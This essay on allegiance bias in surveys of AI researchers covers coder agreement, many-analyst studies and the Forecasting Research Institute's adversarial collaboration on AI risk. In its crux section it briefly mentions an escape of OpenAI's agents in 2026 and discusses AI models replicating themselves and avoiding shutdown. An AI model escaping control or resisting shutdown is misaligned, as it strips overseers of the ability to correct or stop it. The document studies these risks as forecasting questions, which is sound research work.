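Researchers may come to favour a therapy because it works, in which case their allegiance would correlate with good results without biasing them. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, by Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), tested this explanation on 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which work about equally well. If the explanation were right, allegiance should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation in them. This is good evidence against the explanation, but not conclusive, because a therapy's inventor may deliver it better than anyone else does.

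*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder, Gerger and colleagues, 2011) covered 79 comparisons and found that the link between researchers' allegiance and their results was stronger in trials with weaker methods. Bias would produce this pattern, since a weak design leaves more room for it. *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* found that mindfulness did slightly better than other treatments overall, but not in trials where allegiance was absent or balanced.

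Other results fit both explanations. Dragioti and her co-authors found no allegiance effect in trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the therapy as intended (a ratio of 0.99), but a clear one in trials that did not (1.54). The checks may have limited bias, but they may also have made neutral teams deliver the therapy as well as its supporters did, which would remove a real advantage. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) found no allegiance effect when investigators with different allegiances ran a trial of three binge-eating treatments at several sites.

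*Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* stresses the difference between a possible confound and a proved cause. Proving that allegiance is a cause requires assigning it at random, which psychologists have done with expert witnesses. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, a team paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those on the prosecution's side tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution score above about 80% of the defence scores.

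*(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) explains that real court cases could not have settled this, because lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way. Scoring a file with a fixed instrument is also much closer to coding an interview than delivering therapy is. But these experts had a paying client, and a coder's worry about AI could have a weaker or stronger effect than that.

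### Where a view could enter a study of AI researchers

Several teams that study AI researchers have stated their own views or affiliations. Gates hoped that more researchers would work on AI risk, and Field wrote his questionnaire during an AI safety fellowship. AI Impacts acknowledges that its listed affiliations connect it with the AI safety community. On the other side, O'Donovan and colleagues write that the field of AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of "those that are more immediate and unequally distributed", and they call their 3% result "a corrective" to that focus. Readers can use these statements to decide which direction of error to check for, though the statements don't make anyone's results wrong.

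A team's view can affect a study from the choice of question onwards. AI Impacts asked how likely extinction is, while the UCL team asked for one worry, and each question brings out what its team considers important. (The two teams' dispute about method is in "Surveys that ask for probabilities and ratings".)

The invitation can affect who takes part. Field's consent form mentioned AI safety, which may have attracted people who like the subject. The UCL team works at a centre for responsible innovation, and an email from there could attract people who care about fairness and corporate power.

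An interviewer's own view can also affect which answers get a follow-up question. Gates had more replies ready for people who rejected the arguments than for people who accepted them. An interviewer who considers talk of extinction a distraction might do the reverse, pressing a worried researcher to explain exactly how AI would kill everyone but accepting "we'll test it" without asking how. The remedy is to write one challenge to each common answer in advance, whether or not the answer expresses worry, and to use them all.

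Code boundaries are harder for outsiders to judge. Gates's team used the rule that gave the higher share of people accepting the alignment argument. The UCL team coded existential risk separately from alignment and disempowerment, which kept its figure for existential risk low. Each choice favours the stated view of the team that made it, but each also has an ordinary justification. Gates wanted to know whether people could see the force of an argument, and the UCL team's separate codes reflect that people can worry about alignment without worrying about extinction.

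Finally, the team has to choose which result to emphasise and how to word it. The UCL abstract says that "only 3%" of researchers prioritise existential risk, and the word "only" makes the figure sound smaller. AI Impacts emphasises that the median researcher gives extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. It could have led with the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A team could reduce this freedom by writing two headlines before collecting data, one for a high figure and one for a low one, and agreeing on the cutoff between them.

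Both teams have some evidence in their favour. O'Donovan and his co-authors expected researchers' opinions to be "markedly different" from the public's, but reported that the two groups largely shared the same concerns. AI Impacts published its optimistic results alongside the alarming ones. It also argues that it has little reason to please its funders, because money for such surveys has been easy to find. That addresses financial bias, but a team can still favour its own beliefs.

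None of these teams has measured how much its own views changed its results. The closest anyone has come is AI Impacts' finding that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. That is reassuring, but two logos can attract different kinds of people in equal numbers. If AI Impacts assigned the logos at random, it could compare the estimates of extinction risk from people who saw each one. A gap would show that respondents' reaction to the organisers had affected the result.

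### A coding test with two camps

A team can measure the effect of allegiance on coding with little work. In an invented example, the team takes 100 researchers' answers to the alignment argument and removes names, employers and anything that reveals what the person said elsewhere in the interview. It keeps the interviewer's words, so that an answer like "I completely agree" still makes sense. Four coders, working separately, then label each answer as accepting the argument or not. Two of them told the team beforehand that they were concerned about existential risk, and the other two said they were not.

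| Type of answer | Number | Coded as accepting by each concerned coder | Coded as accepting by each unconcerned coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly accepts | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Unclear | 30 | 24 | 4 |
| Plainly rejects | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 54 | 34 |

The two coders who are concerned about AI risk disagree with each other on four answers, and the two unconcerned coders also disagree with each other on four. Each concerned coder disagrees with each unconcerned coder on 20.

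| Coders compared | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two concerned coders | 96% | 0.92 |
| The two unconcerned coders | 96% | 0.91 |
| One from each camp | 80% | 0.61 |

The team would have reported that most researchers accept the argument if it had hired only the concerned coders, and that a third do if it had hired only the unconcerned ones. Kappa would have been almost the same either way, and high enough that nobody would question it. Reporting a single figure for all four coders would also hide the problem, because Fleiss' kappa is 0.70, which looks tolerable.

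Suppose the team asks the 30 people with unclear answers what they meant, and 12 say that they accepted the argument. The true share is then 42%. Both concerned coders had correctly counted those 12 as accepting it, but they had also counted the same ten people who did not. Both unconcerned coders had missed the same six of the 12. These shared mistakes count as agreement in each pair's kappa, which measures only whether the two coders' labels match.

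The average of the two camps, 44%, is close to the truth here only because of the numbers in the example. If 24 of the 30 had accepted the argument, the concerned camp would have been right and the average ten points too low. The test shows how much a result depends on who does the coding, but deciding who is right requires evidence from outside the test, such as the speakers' own explanations. The test also can't detect errors that both camps make. For example, all four coders might code a polite "that's valid" as agreement when the speaker only wanted to change the subject.

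Two coders per camp are too few to show that their views about AI caused the gap between the camps. Four people can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so even if the coders' views had no effect on their coding, the split by camp would show the widest gap one time in three. With four coders per camp there are 35 possible splits, so the same result would happen by chance only one time in 35 and would be much stronger evidence.

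A coder's allegiance can hardly change how they code a clear answer, so if only five answers in 100 were unclear, the two camps' figures could differ by about five points at most. The 2022 interviews contain many mixed answers, so the gap there could be much larger. The coders should go through the disputed answers together and write a rule for each kind. If the camps still differ on new transcripts, the team should publish both figures.

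### Hiding the speaker, and hiring both camps

Experimental evidence supports hiding the speaker's identity from coders. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017), ten coders each labelled 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos, with party names attached at random. Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration if it seemed to come from the Greens. Names of mainstream centre-left parties had no effect. By analogy, hiding a name like LeCun or Yampolskiy probably matters more than hiding that of an unknown PhD student.

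Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the experiment with language models and found that party names affected their labels too, even when the parties weren't extreme. A team should therefore remove names before it gives a transcript to a model. That may not be enough for someone as famous as LeCun, because a model could probably recognise his arguments. The team could ask coders to guess who is speaking, or at least which side the speaker is on, and see how often they are right.

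Hiding the speaker does nothing about the coder's own opinion, which is the reason to use coders from both camps. The best evidence for this comes from therapy trials, such as the one on binge eating. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* similarly recommends trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise its delivery. But supporters of rival therapies can each deliver their own, while coders have to apply the same codebook and may defer to each other, as the undergraduate coder in the think-tank study often did. Coders from opposing camps should therefore finish their separate coding, and the team should save both counts, before anyone discusses a disagreement. ("Opponents who study their disagreement together" covers studies that opponents also design jointly.)

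### Several teams, one set of data

Another safeguard is to give the same data to several teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) lists seven such studies, whose teams regularly reached conflicting conclusions. It is less clear whether the teams' prior beliefs caused the conflict. According to *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), neither beliefs nor expertise explained the differences between 29 teams in a 2018 study.

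A larger experiment seemed to show the opposite. Seventy-one teams stated their views on immigration policy, then ran a total of 1,253 statistical models on the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, found that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects than teams against it, and that five decisions about research design explained about two thirds of the gap. Other participants reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were and rated those of moderate teams highest.

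In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reanalysed the results and argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded academic disciplines effectively removed four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the pattern. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that the effect was statistically significant in only three of 84 models, the original and two close variants. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny making a coding error. They have a reason to adjust for discipline, since training may shape both a researcher's politics and choice of methods. But their finding depends heavily on a few design choices, so for now it is weak evidence of ideological bias.

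With AI agents, researchers can assign beliefs at random. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same immigration data and told some they held pro-immigration views and others they held anti-immigration views. All the agents were told to be rigorous. Each fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and it widened again when they chose which model to report. A gap appeared even when the researchers had shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

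The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents assigned opposite beliefs got almost the same small negative estimates from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took the estimates as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them, and added controls. Both responses are reasonable, but each agent accepted or questioned the estimates according to its assigned belief, and a reader of the final report alone could not tell that it had. A coder who rereads only the surprising transcripts likewise questions only the results they didn't expect.

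This is limited evidence about people, for three reasons. An agent that receives a belief in its instructions may act on it more consistently than a person who holds it. The finding that agents reproduced 72% of the human gap relies on the experiment that Auspurg and Brüderl dispute. And *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave agents an anti-immigration belief and found that they changed different decisions than anti-immigration researchers did, and in different directions.

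Expert review didn't remove the problem. At least two of three human reviewers found no major error in 31 of the agents' 40 reports, and reports from both sides passed. But the reviewers agreed poorly with each other (AC1 was 0.30), so passing review is a weak guarantee of quality. Miao and colleagues propose a different check: running many defensible analyses and reporting the share with results at least as extreme as the published one. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the analyses were among the most extreme 5%.

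There is less evidence for open answers, but it is encouraging. Lakens (2026) describes a study by Makel and others in which two teams separately analysed the same open answers about questionable research practices and found largely the same themes. However, themes are easier to match than percentages, and analysts may be less divided over research practices than over AI risk. The method is at least practical with more analysts, since Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2023) had 65 students and seven researchers analyse parts of the same survey and interview data. The 83 public transcripts from 2022 would suit such a study well. Ten teams could each write a codebook and report what share of interviewees accept the alignment argument, and the spread of their results would be more informative than any single result.

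### Registering the codebook in advance

If a team publishes its codebook before coding starts, it can't redefine a category after seeing how many responses fall into it without readers being able to tell. Public registration also makes it harder to hide an entire study. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* warns that researchers with a strong allegiance may decide not to publish a trial that goes against their expectations. A public register would still show that the trial existed.

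The experiment with AI agents suggests that a partial plan is not enough. When Miao and his co-authors fixed in advance which quantity all the agents had to estimate, similar gaps remained, because the agents could still choose the sample, the controls and the model. An interview study would leave similar room for choice if it registered its definition of "accepts the argument" but not its rule for people who say both yes and no. In the 2022 interviews, changing that rule alone moved the result by 19 points. A useful plan would cover the codes, the treatment of mixed and missing answers, the denominator and the figure that will go in the abstract. A plan would not make a biased definition fair, so people from both camps should read it before the team registers it.

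### Asking the speakers, and stating a position

Interviewees know better than any coder what they meant, so a team can send each of them a short summary to correct. The 2022 interviewees would probably have cooperated, since nearly all of those whom Gates emailed months later replied. AI Impacts does a similar check earlier, by asking test respondents to say aloud what they think its questions mean.

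When speakers correct summaries of their interviews, they may tidy up a contradiction that was real at the time, or describe what they believe now. Someone who dismissed the risk in February 2022 might well soften the summary after the incidents of 2026. The team should therefore send summaries within days and keep the original codes beside the corrected ones. It could also randomly assign each summary to a concerned or an unconcerned coder. If speakers mostly corrected the concerned coders' summaries towards doubt and the unconcerned coders' towards worry, the team would have measured the effect of allegiance directly.

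The easiest safeguard is for the team to state its position, which Dragioti and colleagues recommend for every trial. The review that recommended trials supervised by both sides also cites research suggesting that researchers who accept that allegiance could affect them may be affected less. But people are poor judges of their own bias. In follow-up surveys, the forensic experts knew about allegiance in general but often did not think it applied to them. Luborsky and colleagues found that researchers' ratings of their own allegiance agreed only moderately with ratings by their colleagues. An AI study could therefore print two sentences about the team's view of existential risk, one from the team and one from a critic who knows its work. Readers would then know which way the team leans, but they would still need something like the coding test to find out by how much.

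## Opponents who study their disagreement together

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design and run a study together. They agree in advance which results would support each side, so it is harder for the losing side to blame the test afterwards.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman used the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) to study a dispute about a well-known error. After reading a description of a woman called Linda, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. (AI Impacts' respondents may have made the same error about extinction through loss of control.) Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears if the question asks how many people fit each description. He also thought some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as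 everyone in either group. Daniel Kahneman disagreed, so the two agreed on experiments and ran them with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already worked this way. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a 2021 replication had mixed results and found no support for the idea that people misread "and".

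Opponents who work together seldom convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had tried it whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers that the study classed as "complicated".

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023, bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

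The eleven sceptics had taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament, where experts and forecasters tried to persuade each other about existential risks. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, and two were experts in a relevant field. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the institute or other participants with their reasoning. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first of them.

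The project lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Participants also argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

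The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but billions of people survive.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
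|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The fall in the concerned group's median from 25% to 20% is weak evidence that discussion helped, because it depends on one person. The participant in the middle of the group made the same change, and without it the median would have stayed at 25%. This person explained that people had begun to take the risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were reacting. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave reasons of this kind. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

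A comparison group would have helped separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news. The institute could have asked similar people for estimates in April and again in June, without any discussion in between.

### What a crux is worth

The institute wanted questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. An event that would completely change someone's mind is of little use if it will almost certainly never happen, so the institute weighted each possible change of mind by the probability the person gave to the event that would cause it.

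In this invented example, the question is whether testers will find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 35% | 10.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 15% | 0.5% |

The concerned person's estimate would rise 15 points after a yes and fall 5 after a no, so its average movement is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5, or 7.5 points. The sceptic's estimate would move by an average of 0.05 × 9.5 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.95 points. A yes would make the sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptic gives it only a 5% chance.

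The possible rises and falls in a person's estimate should balance when weighted by probability. If they don't, the person should already have changed the estimate. One sceptic in the study noticed during a call that their own forecast didn't balance. They had guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded that it was too low and raised it tenfold.

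The next step is to ask whether the answer would bring the two people closer together. They are now 19 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to 24.5 points, and a no would narrow it to 14.5. They also disagree about how likely a yes is, so the institute takes the geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 3 and 1 to 19, which gives a combined chance of about 12%. The expected gap is then 0.12 × 24.5 + 0.88 × 14.5, or about 15.7 points, so resolving this crux would narrow the gap by about 3.3 points on average.

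A question can shrink the expected gap in points between two people only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. If they thought a yes equally likely, the expected gap could not shrink, because neither expects their own estimate to move on average.

The institute's published scores use logarithms instead of points. For one person, a question's value is

P(yes) × D(estimate if yes, estimate now) + P(no) × D(estimate if no, estimate now)

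where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Rosenberg and colleagues chose this because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But D scores the second change nearly nine times as high as the first. They also report each score as a percentage of the maximum, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On that scale, the first change scores about six times as high as the second, so the percentages fit their purpose better.

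### The best crux closed about one point

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and gave four questions about an hour each.

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

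For the pair with the median score, the calculation went like this.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a yes was about 22%. The report gives an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.22 points (5.35%). Weighting the table's figures directly gives 21.67 points, a reduction of about 1.0 point (4.5%). The two results seem to differ because the institute applied a percentage from its logarithmic scores to a gap in points. By either calculation, about 95% of the gap would remain.

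The expected narrowing comes from the answer "no", because the concerned side will worry a little less if years go by without these capabilities appearing. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that answer only a 1% chance.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 does not settle this question alone, because the question requires evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities. The institute had foreseen the problem that people interpret the same event according to what they already expect, as Bengio and LeCun did with the escape.

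Each side's most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the typical superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic would not have moved at all in response to those researchers, so learning the answer to the concerned group's question would be expected to widen the gap between the sides, from 30 points to about 33 for the median pair on that question.

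Six questions scored zero for the median person on both sides, meaning that the answer would not change that person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are released. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which accompanies the study's data, gives the example of a study participant called Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people.

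The answers behind these scores were sometimes unstable. The institute asked participants how likely a catastrophe would be if AI had caused two disasters, the second much worse than the first. The median answer among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the institute asked again and allowed about an hour. The same disasters had changed from a reason for more worry to a reason for less. Concerned participants had also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public were responding.

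### Why opinions hardly moved

Rosenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the two sides disagreed simply because they misunderstood each other, since in a final survey each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A stricter test would be to mix summaries from both sides, remove the names, and ask the concerned participants which ones their own side had written.

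Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap, at least on the questions the institute tried. This is partly because someone whose estimate is 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, so no single question can be expected to move that person far.

The groups differed much more about when things would happen. These are their median answers.

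| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm at any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

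Medians for separate periods do not necessarily add up to the median for the whole period. Severe harm here includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10.

The sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would be developed, but they expected its full effects to take centuries. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

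The two groups agree less than their similar totals in the last row suggest, because the category is so broad. The concerned group gave a 12% chance to AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance to human misuse of AI causing a large fall in well-being, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

The institute traces the dispute to four questions: how soon AI will far exceed people in everything relevant, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. All four are about causes or the future, as were most of the disagreements about existential risk in the podcast study. Several sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. The two sides may therefore agree more about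 policy than about their forecasts.

A disagreement about who has the burden of proof underlay the four questions. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was that people will go on living safely beside something much more intelligent than themselves.

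The choice of starting point can produce most of the gap between risk estimates. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. One concerned participant called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

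Readers of the institute's summary argued about what this implies. One suggested that the concerned side relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against it. That is a fair reason for the concerned side to be less confident, but most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years, so it does little to show who is right about 2100. A third reader asked whether the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Repeating the project with the same people and a different topic would answer that.

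### How much twenty-two people can show

The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate disagreement in the wider field. Its choice of sceptics also made agreement less likely, because they had already been through a tournament designed to change minds and had finished it with estimates below 1%. People who had never heard the arguments might have changed their estimates more.

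Most of the sceptics were forecasters, while the concerned group were researchers who worked on AI or knew it well. The sceptics' preference for historical precedent over theory may therefore reflect how forecasters work. This difference in profession also means that the study offers only indirect evidence about why AI researchers disagree with each other. A sample of worried and unworried authors from the same machine-learning conferences would be better for that purpose.

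With eleven people on each side, chance had a large effect on the ranking of the cruxes. When the institute resampled its participants, only a few of the top questions reliably kept their places. Even the sceptics' best question, about superforecasters changing their minds, beat any given rival in only about three quarters of the samples. The 121 pairs do little to reduce this uncertainty because they all come from the same 22 people.

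The joint format protected against some faults of the other studies. Participants could defend their own views rather than rely on an opponent's version of them. Both sides proposed questions, saw some of the results and suggested changes to the institute's account of where they disagreed. This makes loaded wording and one-sided interpretation less likely, as does using coders from both camps ("When the research team has a view of its own"). But an organiser still has to choose the participants and the final questions, and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, also recommended participants. Its staff suggested reading for the sceptics, and its researchers were to judge how some questions had turned out.

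The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), and the institute has published its anonymised data and code. Most of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, and some already look too cautious. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by then, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has since solved many open problems, though whether this counts as a yes depends on the question's exact criteria. If one group's forecasts are more accurate overall, that will be only modest evidence in its favour, since a person can predict 2030 well and still be wrong about 2100.

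### A panel that answers repeatedly

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group of experts repeatedly and asks them to explain their forecasts in writing. Answers to separate surveys can differ because each survey draws a different sample. A panel avoids this problem, but some people drop out, so the cleanest comparison uses only those who answered both times.

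The written rationales can show why a forecast changed. If a panellist moves the date for some achievement five years earlier, the explanation may mention a new model, a better argument or a mistake in the earlier answer. Counting these reasons across the panel takes the same work as in interviews, including a codebook and a check on agreement between coders. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* suggested asking panellists how particular interventions would change the risks. That would make the panel more like the 2023 project, since each answer would show what a panellist's estimate depends on.

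In November 2025 the panel's results needed a correction because of how a question was worded. The question asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel would later choose a certain scenario as the best description of AI progress, but the published results presented this share as the probability of the scenario.

The share of a panel expected to choose an answer can differ greatly from the probability that the panel as a whole will choose it. Suppose every panellist forecasts that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress". They might all see a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Or they might all be sure that progress will be close to the borderline, with 30% of the panel calling it rapid and the rest calling it moderate. In the first case, the probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is also 30%. In the second,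 it is zero, because most panellists will choose "moderate". Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the forecasts alone, but they might be able to from the written rationales.
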